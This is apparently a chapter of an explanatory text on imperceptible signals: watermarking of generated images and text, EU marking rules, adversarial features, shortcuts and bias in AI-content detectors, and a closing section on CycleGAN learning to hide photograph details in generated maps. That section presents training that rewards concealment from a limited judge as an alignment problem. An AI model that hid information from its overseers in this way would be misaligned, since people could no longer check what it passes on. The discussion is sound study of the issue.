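An MP3 or JPEG encoder estimates how much error people will miss and allows that much in order to save bits. An image watermark uses changes that people will miss to carry a message. The classical method starts with a just-noticeable-difference (JND) map, which gives the largest change to each pixel that viewers will not notice. The map might allow a change of one brightness level in a clear sky and six in gravel, where the texture masks the change.

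A secret key then generates a random-looking pattern w of +1s and −1s, and the encoder changes each pixel i to

x′(i) = x(i) + m · J(i) · w(i)

where J(i) is the allowance from the map and m is one bit of the message, written as +1 or −1. To read the bit, a program with the key multiplies each pixel by w(i) and adds up the results. The scene has nothing to do with w, so its contributions mostly cancel, while those of the mark all have the same sign. A total far above zero means +1, one far below means −1, and one near zero means that there is no mark.

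Suppose that the map allows a change of one level in every pixel of a 512 by 512 picture, and that the picture's detail varies with a standard deviation of 10. The mark is a tenth as strong as the detail in a single pixel, but over all 262,144 pixels it stands out by 0.1 × √262,144, or about 51 standard deviations. By the same square-root rule, a program can detect a slight preference for a word across hundreds of texts. If the message has 100 bits and each gets a hundredth of the pixels, every bit still stands out by about 5 standard deviations. But if compression weakens the mark to a tenth of its strength, that falls to 0.5 standard deviations and the message is unreadable.

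Compression particularly threatens hidden marks because it discards the detail that people are least likely to see, which is also where a mark is easiest to hide. If JPEG rounds the strength of a fine pattern to the nearest multiple of 121, a mark that adds 4 to that strength usually still leaves it rounded to 0. For a coarse pattern rounded to the nearest multiple of 10, the original strength can fall anywhere between two multiples, so adding 4 pushes about 40% of the values up to the next multiple and preserves an average shift of 4 across many blocks. A durable mark therefore has to use patterns that the compressor keeps, which it does because people are likely to notice changes there.

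### SynthID in pictures

Google's SynthID learns where to put the mark instead of calculating a map. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks, an encoder f that marks a finished picture and a decoder g that looks for the mark. Training minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ penalises wrong answers, and τ is a random everyday change such as cropping or compression. The perceptual distance d between the original and the marked picture must stay below a threshold ε, which represents the just-noticeable difference. Raising ε makes the mark easier for machines to read but also easier for people to see.

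No formula for d matches human vision well enough to show whether a mark is invisible. Two rival watermarks scored well on automatic measures of quality, but people often noticed flaws in the pictures. Google's developers therefore compared marked and unmarked copies side by side themselves. They wanted a mark so faint that they would pick out the marked copy only 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to chance. They included pictures in which a mark is hard to hide, such as logos, pixel art and slow gradients.

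Outside raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time. The developers called the mark invisible if there was no statistically significant difference in how often raters found flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. In the published test, raters gave 5,000 judgements of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked pictures for each of eight watermarks, and SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, added the fewest flaws. This is good evidence that the mark rarely bothers anyone, but it does not show that nobody can see it. If raters found flaws in 20% of unmarked pictures, a test of this size could easily miss a rise of one percentage point.

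Gowal and colleagues tested detection by marking 10,000 photographs and applying 30 common changes to them. They set each detector's cut-off to flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures across the harshest versions of those changes. The table shows the share of marked pictures that three of the systems detected.

| Change to the picture | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
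| All 30 changes, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | 72% |
| All 30 changes, full strength | 99.7% | 83.4% | 67% |
| Several changes combined, full strength | 98.1% | 56.0% | 27% |

StegaStamp also had the most visible mark of the eight, so a stronger signal did not make up for a design that could not withstand geometric changes. A company ran these tests to evaluate its own product, and its engineers chose which changes to apply.

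If 5% of the pictures in a feed carried the mark, about one flag in 50 would be wrong at the rates for full-strength changes, a far smaller share than for Claude Fable 5 on portraits. But Fernandez cites a figure of 3.2 billion images shared online per day in 2020, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 3 million of them. A public service needs a stricter cut-off, or the option of giving no answer in doubtful cases.

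PPC Land reports that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by 19 May 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now check a file with a public detector, which also covers output from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA.

### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

Plain text has no fine detail below the threshold of sight, so a watermark has to use the choice of words. Where a language model considers several words about equally likely, any of them will do, and a key can decide between them. One well-known scheme works like this (a "word" here is a token):

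1. A program combines the secret key with the previous word to produce a random-looking number, and uses it to split the vocabulary into halves. One half is the favoured list for this position.
2. The sampler multiplies the probability of every favoured word by some factor, such as 2, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the favoured words had half the probability between them, they now have two thirds.
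3. The sampler picks a word at random as usual, and the process repeats with a new list.
4. Later, a program with the key recreates the list for each position and counts how many words of the text are on theirs.

No word is favoured everywhere, so there is no overused word, such as "delve", for a reader to notice. The program that counts the favoured words needs only the key and the text, not the language model.

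In unmarked text, about half the words are on their lists by chance. If a text has T words and g of them are on their lists, the score is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

In a 200-word text, chance alone would put about 100 words on their lists. If the program finds 130, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would reach that count. This false-alarm rate comes from coin-toss probabilities rather than a sample of human writing, so an unusual style or unfamiliar subject doesn't raise it. Repetition can, because each time a phrase recurs, the same coin tosses are counted again. Fernandez's thesis includes tests meant to keep the false-alarm rate low for language-model watermarks.

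The mark is harder to detect in short texts. If 65% of a 50-word passage is on the lists, as in the longer text, z is only 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unmarked passages would reach. Predictable text also weakens the mark. When one word has a probability of 97%, doubling the probability of all the others raises their combined share only from 3% to about 6%, so the model nearly always writes the same word with or without the mark. Post-training makes such positions more common by narrowing the choice of likely words.

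### When nobody without the key can find the mark

The favoured list changes the model's writing slightly. Suppose the next word can be one of two, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and only one of them is on the list. Doubling the listed word's weight raises the likely word's probability to 94.7% if the likely word is listed, and lowers it to 81.8% if the other word is. The average over all keys is 88.3% instead of 90%, so the marked model picks the unlikely word a little too often.

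Another method avoids this. The key gives each word v a random-looking number r_v between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the word with the largest value of

r_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that word. Over all possible keys, each word wins with probability exactly p_v. In the example, the 10% word wins only when its number is very high. With 0.99 against 0.8, it wins by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 to 0.8^(1/0.9) ≈ 0.78.

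A program with the key looks up the number for each word in the text. These numbers average 0.5 in unmarked text. In marked text, the number for a word that had probability p averages 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 if the word was one of two equally likely choices and 0.5 if it was certain. The program again needs enough words that were not close to certain to detect the difference.

Without the key, the total variation distance between marked and unmarked passages is zero, so no detector can do better than chance, however closely it examines the text. The distance grows with the length of the text for someone who has the key, because the evidence is in the match between the text and the key.

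This guarantee holds only if the numbers are indistinguishable from random ones in practice and the program never uses any of them twice. If the same preceding words always lead to the same numbers, a model asked the same question repeatedly may keep giving the same answer, and a person who collects the answers could notice. Gowal and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that mark pictures during generation. Some of these methods provably preserve quality but can reduce variety, and they say this reduction is "incredibly difficult to test for".

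### The European marking duty

Watermarks became much more relevant to companies on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Paragraph 2, as given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt.

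Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and lists source code among the outputs that need no mark.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for imperceptible watermarks, though paragraph 2 neither mentions watermarks nor requires the mark to be invisible. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with paragraph 2. For pictures, sound and video, signatories generally add both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. OpenAI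 says it uses both because metadata can hold more information but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must mark text longer than 200 tokens, even though the mark may be less reliable than in very long text. To compensate, they may restrict the text detector to verified experts. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. On 5 October, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU.

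Article 50 requires anyone who uses the system professionally to label deepfakes in a way that people can perceive. The machine-readable mark does not fulfil this duty.

### Planned marks and accidental traces as evidence

A detected watermark shows that a tool from a known company processed the file, unless the result is a false alarm or a forgery. An accidental trace is rarely as conclusive, and may show only that a real photograph passed through an autoencoder. But a watermark does not show how much of a picture is invented either, since Google also marks photographs that people edit with its AI.

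Planned marks also survive compression better than accidental traces, which survive only if they happen to be in detail that the compressor keeps. Even light JPEG compression made the detector AIDE much less accurate, but developers can train a watermark to withstand it.

The main weakness of watermarks is that the generator's maker has to cooperate. Fact-checkers found SynthID in the picture of Maduro because the person who made it had used Google's tools. If half the pictures in a collection are generated and 60% of those have a readable mark, a picture without a mark still has a 29% chance of being generated. When a generator's maker adds no mark, accidental traces may be the only evidence in the file.

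People can also remove or forge marks, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. The risk of tampering is one reason to keep the key secret, but then everyone else has to trust the company that holds it. When Google's detector wrongly labelled politicians' pictures, outsiders could compare its answers with what the politicians said, but they had no key with which to rerun the test themselves. Gowal and colleagues hope that cryptographic signatures will eventually let the public verify marks directly.

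### A hearing test for machines

*When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, November 2026) proposes using imperceptible signals to identify the listener instead of the source. Websites keep out automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, short puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, but fewer such puzzles remain as programs improve. The proposed test reverses this approach by asking about sounds that a waveform contains but people do not hear, and accepting only the answer a person would give.

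The counting task plays ten items, most of them a second long, and asks how many segments there were. Some are plainly audible bursts of noise. Others are tones at 23 to 24 hertz, where human hearing is very insensitive, or noises 65 to 68 decibels weaker than the audible ones. The rest are bursts with a silent gap of at most 2.5 milliseconds, which listeners hear as one sound although the waveform contains two. If the ten items are four audible bursts, two deep tones, two faint noises and two interrupted bursts, a person should answer 6. The waveform contains 12 segments, but the website would reject 12 as an answer.

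In a pilot study of 20 people, 90% to 95% heard what the researchers expected for each kind of sound. In the main study, 45 of 50 adults passed the counting task, typically in about half a minute. Seven audio-language models, which accept sound along with text, tried 100 challenges under eight strategies, and none passed more than 17%. When the researchers told the models to answer as an ordinary listener would, the best pass rate was 16%.

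A second task asks visitors to label sounds as rising, falling, noise or having no clear trend. It relies mostly on sounds that people can hear but perceive differently from what an instrument measures, such as a tone that seems to rise forever. On this task, 78% of people passed, compared with at most 19% for the models. When visitors had to pass both tasks, the rates were 76% for people and 3% for the models.

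The test separated people from these models well, but the results only weakly support the explanation that the models failed because they counted sounds people cannot hear. The correct count is always between 2 and 8, so a program that always answered 5 would pass about one challenge in seven (14%). The models' best score, 17%, is hardly better. If the models had been counting inaudible sounds, their rejected answers should have been too high. But in 41 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy that Bao and colleagues analysed, fewer than half of the rejected answers were too high.

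Four models gave answers that were too high in 80% to 100% of their failures, but only after the researchers had shown them a solved example. The answer to that example was 8, the highest count in the test, so a model that repeated it would produce the same pattern.

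## Why can a feature that predicts well still mislead the overseer?

A test score shows how well a feature predicts the right answer on one collection of examples. An overseer applies the feature to other examples, often for another purpose, and it can then mislead in several ways. A tiny change to an example may reverse the feature's prediction. The feature may reflect how someone assembled the test rather than how a generator works. It may carry information that nobody can inspect, such as a patient's race. Or it may measure something other than what the overseer wants to know.

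### Useful features that a tiny change reverses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a bear may call it a truck after a change that people take for faint noise, if they notice it at all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such errors often come from features that do predict the answer but mean nothing to people. Many researchers had regarded the errors as defects of the networks.

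In their definitions, a feature f(x) is any number that a program can compute from a picture x, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ that the definition allows:

average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts well on ordinary inputs but can fail when someone changes the input slightly. Suppose that cat pictures are 0.1 brightness levels lighter than some reference and dog pictures 0.1 levels darker, while each pixel varies independently by about 5 levels. A single pixel is almost useless for telling them apart. Averaging 10,000 pixels shrinks the variation to 0.05 levels, so a rule based on average brightness is right 97.7% of the time. But darkening a cat picture by 0.2 levels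 on average, far too little to see, gives it the brightness of a typical dog picture. The rule is wrong on 97.7% of cat pictures darkened this way.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features. They started with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

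The new network was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing gives 10%, and the network should have done little better than that if the alterations had been meaningless noise. The alterations could have leaked some visible evidence into the training set by making a picture look slightly more like its new class, and a follow-up by Goh did find a small leak. A second version of the experiment deals with this by choosing the new class by a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. A network that learned from the visible dog would then call ordinary dogs cats.

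| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even in the last row, where everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, the networks learned enough from the invisible alterations to do far better than chance.

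The central result has held up. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that were initially sceptical replicated and extended the findings. But in one extension, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are simply defects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples can also arise because a network stores more features than it has room for, and the features interfere with one another.

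Non-robust features that are useful to a network trained on labels may be much less useful to networks that learn in other ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures containing only non-robust features, using four methods. One method learns from labels, and the other three learn without them, by matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The researchers then measured how accurately a simple rule could name objects from what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures. On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, the share was 65% for the network trained on labels, 14% for noise removal and 7% for matching copies. With robust features, the shares were 88%, 86% and 78%.

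Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This means a feature can be excellent for one task and give an overseer almost no information about any other. The earlier result still stands, because the networks trained on labels did learn something that worked on ordinary pictures. Li and colleagues' tests cast more doubt on a related claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on robust features alone gives a robust network. Such networks showed limited resistance to stronger attacks, and hardly any when trained without labels.

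A non-robust feature is good evidence for an overseer only as long as nothing disturbs it. Ordinary file handling may disturb it by accident, and people can also do so on purpose.

### What people and networks each ignore

People can detect adversarial changes to some extent. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 389 people compared pairs of nearly identical pictures with no time limit. For example, both pictures might show the same omelette, with one altered to make networks more likely to label it "cat" and the other to make them more likely to label it "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, people tended to choose the one that the networks favoured. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose that picture 52% of the time, while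 a network that had not been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

The researchers also asked which copy looked more like a truck, and the answers to the two questions differed systematically, which a simple preference for the cleaner copy would not explain. The effect also grew with the size of the alteration, and it resembles Peirce and Jastrow's result with weights. A bias of two percentage points is reliable over hundreds of people, but it is too small for a single reviewer to use.

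Earlier studies, mostly with plainly visible patterns, disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could anticipate the labels machines would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement dropped to near chance after controlling for the experimenters' choice of images and answer options. The experiment with paired copies avoids part of this problem because both copies show the same object and neither answer fits it.

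Networks are also insensitive to some differences that matter to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for inputs that a network treats as equivalent. They recorded a network's internal activity in response to a natural picture or sound, then adjusted random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage. The result is called a model metamer, after the colour-science term for physically different lights that look the same. From the matched stage onwards, the network responds almost identically to the two inputs, and it gives them the same label.

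People then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages well, but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages of ten vision networks. Many of those pictures looked like noise. Recognition followed the same pattern for two speech networks, when listeners had to identify a word out of 793. Training the networks to resist adversarial changes made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder than natural pictures and sounds.

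When people could not recognise a network's metamers (different inputs that the network treats as the same), other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what each network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and it can miss differences that are obvious to people. A network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still assign a dog and a patch of static to the same class with equal confidence. Ordinary photographs rarely expose this problem, so researchers had to search for inputs that did.

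### Shortcuts in the test data

A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to recognise grass and then miss a cow on a beach. The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data without being what the test is supposed to measure. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) explains why detectors of generated pictures are especially prone to shortcuts. A cow is still recognisable in a compressed picture, but a detector has to find faint traces left by the generator, and compressing or resizing a picture also leaves faint traces, which the detector may learn instead.

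Many collections of test pictures contain such a shortcut. People who assemble them usually download real photographs as JPEG files and save generated pictures as PNG files, which discard no image data. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors learn this difference. They trained a detector on one part of GenImage, a large collection with this shortcut, and tested it on real face photographs stored without JPEG compression.

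| Real photographs stored as | Share recognised as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The test uses only real photographs because compressing a generated picture may destroy the generator's trace, which could also explain why a detector changes its answer. A real photograph has no such trace, so the detector must have been treating JPEG's marks as a sign of authenticity. It wrongly flagged one in five uncompressed photographs as generated.

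Size was another shortcut. BigGAN, one generator in the collection, produces only pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, and the detector trained on its output was accurate on most real photographs except very small ones. Grommelt and colleagues then selected training pictures that matched in both compression and size. Average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though less than a quarter of the training pictures remained. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, a generator whose pictures have the same dimensions, which suggests that size had inflated their earlier score.

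*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which every real picture has one table of JPEG rounding steps and every generated picture has another. A program could sort them perfectly by reading the start of each file, without looking at the pixels. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.996 on this set, and the researchers state that they can't tell how much of that score comes from signs of generation and how much from differences in compression.

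In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression appeared to improve a detector, although compression would be expected to destroy evidence. The real pictures were already JPEG files and the generated ones were PNGs, so compressing both changed the generated ones more. Giving all the pictures the same format reversed the trend but didn't change the ranking of the detectors, so some comparisons from a flawed test can still be correct.

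Accuracy alone often fails to reveal a shortcut. Ricker and colleagues instead follow a detector's score C(x), its estimated probability that picture x is generated, before and after some everyday transformation T:

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

Suppose a detector gives real pictures an average score of 0.2 and generated ones 0.8. If blurring moves the averages to 0.4 and 0.6, the shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel, so the detector has become less certain without favouring either answer. If the averages instead move to 0.6 and 0.9, the shifts add up to +0.5, and the detector now treats blur as a sign of generation. Ricker and colleagues call the first case a lack of robustness and the second a bias. Their summary score averages the absolute value of this sum over several strengths of the transformation, and runs from 0 to 2.

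To check the measure, they trained a detector to be biased by giving it uncompressed real photographs and compressed generated ones. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.05 for a detector trained on real and generated images that had received the same treatment. Compressing a real photograph added an average of 0.62 to the biased detector's estimate of the probability that it was generated. They then tested six published detectors with six transformations, including resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and found some bias in all six detectors. As compression increased, one detector's scores drifted steadily towards one answer, but its accuracy on the main collection improved, so it would have passed a standard robustness test.

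### Detectors that pay little attention to visible flaws

*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors use the flaws that people can check, such as a hand with six fingers. For a collection called X-AIGD, twelve annotators outlined the visible flaws, from odd textures to impossible reflections, in just over 3,000 pictures from 13 generators. Each picture went through three rounds of marking. If detectors relied on these flaws, they should do better on pictures with more of them.

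The accuracy of seven existing detectors was not significantly related to the area that the flaws covered, or to two automatic measures of picture quality. The detectors also did not do consistently better on pictures with visible flaws than on pictures without them. The researchers then mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to each detector's answer. Even for the detector that matched the annotators best, the overlap between those parts and the areas the annotators marked was only 9% of the combined area.

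The evidence is weaker than "seven detectors" suggests, because four of them were right only 49% to 53% of the time on this collection, and a detector that no longer works can't show much about what it relies on. The finding rests mainly on the two that still worked reasonably well, with accuracies of 77% and 83%. Maps of this kind also show only roughly what a network uses.

A further experiment supports the conclusion, though. Xiao and colleagues trained one network both to judge pictures and to outline their flaws. It learned to outline some flaws, with a 27% overlap with the annotators' markings, but it judged pictures no more accurately than a network trained only to judge (89.1% compared with 89.3%). Its judgments still seemed to depend heavily on parts of the picture that the annotators had left unmarked.

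Features that people cannot perceive can be good evidence. A trace left by a generator's decoder, for example, may be a better sign that an image was generated than a strange hand. But an overseer who sees only a score of 0.97 cannot tell whether it came from a decoder's trace, a JPEG table or the file size. If the image also has an obvious flaw, the overseer may assume that the flaw explains the score, when the detector would have given the same score without it.

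### Information that nobody can inspect

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from their results that as long as a model relies on features people cannot perceive, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Medical imaging shows how much people may miss as a result.

Radiologists widely believed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them partly on images from other hospitals. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

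The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation, by checking how well other facts about the patients predicted race.

| Information given to the program | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| X-ray images | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | about 0.65 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms gave 0.81) | 0.61 |

Removing bone density information from the X-rays or covering any one part of the image made little difference to how well the networks did. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough. The networks still did well after a filter had removed all the coarse structure and left images in which people could make out no anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues found no single property that explained the result, though they say several together might explain part of it.

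Other studies have found weaker effects. One that Gichoya and colleagues discuss reached only 0.66 on a smaller set of 1,296 chest X-rays, perhaps because its model was trained differently. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately but predicted race poorly, and that the race predictions also transferred badly between hospitals. Its experiments suggest that the models predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Because race is a social category, it seems likely that models also predict it indirectly from X-rays, but nobody has identified how.

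A network trained to find disease could use race as a shortcut. If doctors had diagnosed disease less often in one group in the training data, the network could learn to predict it less often in that group. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* concerns the most harmful form of this error, in which a program labels a sick patient healthy and the patient goes untreated. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models made this mistake more often for Black patients and for women.

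An average can hide the difference. Suppose a program finds 90% of cases in a group that makes up four fifths of the sick patients, but only 65% in the remaining fifth. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%, which may look acceptable. A radiologist who reviews its answers one at a time sees no sign of race in any image, so has no reason to suspect a pattern. Removing race from the patient's record does not help, because the program can infer it from the image.

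Even if a network can read race from an image, a particular disease model may not use race, and differences in accuracy can have other causes. Features that people cannot see can also reduce unfairness. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays, which offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. A doctor could not tell by looking harder at the image whether the program had found a feature that adds to unfairness or one that reduces it.

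### False flags on non-native writers

Text detectors can disadvantage a group even without data on who belongs to it. Several treat predictable wording as a sign that a machine wrote the text. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar phrases, which can make their writing predictable enough to be flagged as machine-written.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they recognised most essays by American eighth-graders as human. The two sets of essays also differed in topic and setting, so the writers' first language may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is hard to defend a tool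 that wrongly flags most of the honest writers in any group.

All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, we would expect about three such essays at most, since 0.61⁷ is roughly 3%. Agreement between detectors is therefore weak confirmation when they all respond to the same property of the text. Testing another essay by the same student is also weak confirmation, because the two essays share the student's style.

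Later evidence shows that detectors need not be biased against learners of English. In its developers' own tests, the detector Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by such writers, and correcting the grammar did not change that figure. This doesn't show that other detectors are unbiased, or that Binoculars is unbiased on other kinds of writing, and a school that buys a commercial service may not know which detection method it uses.

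### When few items are generated

Even an unbiased detector can be wrong in most of its accusations. Take one that flags 95% of generated items and 2% of real ones. Its sensitivity (d') is about 3.7, higher than that of any model in Kim and colleagues' portrait test. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on π, the proportion of items that are generated:

share of flags that are correct = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π))

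| Per 10,000 items | 5% generated | 1% generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated items flagged | 475 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
| Real items flagged | 190 of 9,500 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 71% | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, real items are so much more common that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the generated items it correctly flags. A developer who tests on equal numbers of real and generated items would find that 98% of the flags are correct, but that figure is a poor guide to how many would be correct at a newspaper's picture desk or in a class where almost everyone writes their own essays.

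False flags also accumulate for each student. If a student has a 2% chance of a false flag on each essay and the false flags are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 essays is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For a student whose style resembles machine text, the false flags are not independent, and the chance per essay may be far above 2%.

### A correct flag can answer the wrong question

Even a detector that makes no mistakes identifies only where an output came from, not whether its content is true. The pictures of Maduro in custody were fabricated, although the capture had taken place, and a real photograph of an old flood can mislead people if someone presents it as current. Many outputs also have a mixed origin, such as an abstract whose English a language model has corrected, or the real photographs that Nebioglu and colleagues passed through an autoencoder.

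Provenance may be of little help to an overseer whose real concern is deception. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 posts contain generated pictures, and 20% of those (100) mislead people. Only 2% of the other 9,500 (190) do so, mostly through false captions on real photographs. Posts with generated pictures are ten times as likely to mislead, so the trace is a useful predictor of deception. Yet an overseer who removes every post flagged by a perfect detector of generated pictures would delete 400 harmless posts and leave 190 of the 290 misleading ones in place.

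A better detector cannot reduce either number, because neither comes from a detection error. To find the misleading posts, the overseer has to compare their claims with other evidence about the event. The overseer also has to judge harm separately, because a true and authentic photograph can expose someone's home address, while a generated picture of a dragon may not deceive or hurt anyone.

The same gap matters when an overseer uses flags to grade work. A teacher may want to know whether a student understands the material, and an editor whether an article is accurate. In both cases, a trace of AI generation can be a reason to ask further questions. But a student can copy a wrong argument from a book without leaving that trace, and an article drafted by a model may be entirely correct.

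## What happens when a model is trained against an overseer with limited perception?

Developers also use judgements of outputs to train models. Training makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including properties the judge cannot perceive. One example involves CycleGAN, a program that turns one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps.

### A map that contained a photograph

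In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. CycleGAN trains two networks together, F to turn photographs into maps and G to turn maps into photographs.

Training makes two demands on them. The first is that generated maps and photographs look real, and two more networks, called discriminators, enforce it in the same way as the second network in a GAN. The second is that a round trip returns the original picture. For a photograph x and a map y, the loss is

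‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The second requirement is meant to ensure that the map shows the same place as the photograph, and the networks met it suspiciously well. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, yet G put the dots back exactly where they had been when it reconstructed the photograph. G restored details that weren't visible in the map for nearly every photograph.

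When the researchers then increased the local contrast of the generated maps, areas that had looked blank showed a fine pattern that a real map lacked. They also added random noise to the maps to see how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did almost as much damage as any stronger noise, and JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint signal at a very fine scale, rather than in the streets and blocks that people see.

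The loss rewarded a hidden signal, although nobody had asked for one. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so many photographs fit the same map. If a map has ten roofs and each could be any of four colours, there are 4¹⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. A map with no hidden signal would give G no way to tell which combination was right, but 20 extra bits would identify it, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels in which to put them. Any adjustment that made F's maps carry a little more of this information, or made G better at using it, lowered the loss. Chu and colleagues also found that G became more sensitive to faint signals as training went on, so changes in both networks helped pass on the hidden information.

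Training made no use of the hidden bit in the earlier toy example, but CycleGAN learned to use the hidden part of the picture. The discriminators evidently did not penalise the signal enough to prevent this, probably because their capacity was limited, though Chu and colleagues do not explain why.

This case is a small example of a problem in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend: training can reward concealment. The developers wanted a translation between photographs and maps, but they wrote a loss that the model could satisfy only by hiding information in the maps. Training produced maps that satisfied the loss and looked right, without any intention to deceive.

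The comparison has limits. No person rated the maps during training. The loss also sent exact corrections from the network that read the signal to the network that wrote it, which is much more direct feedback than a rater's score. The signal was also fragile, and it was easy to find once someone suspected it, because the rebuilt photographs contained details that no map could have supplied. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, which would remove the reason to hide it.

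### What the maker knows and the judge does not

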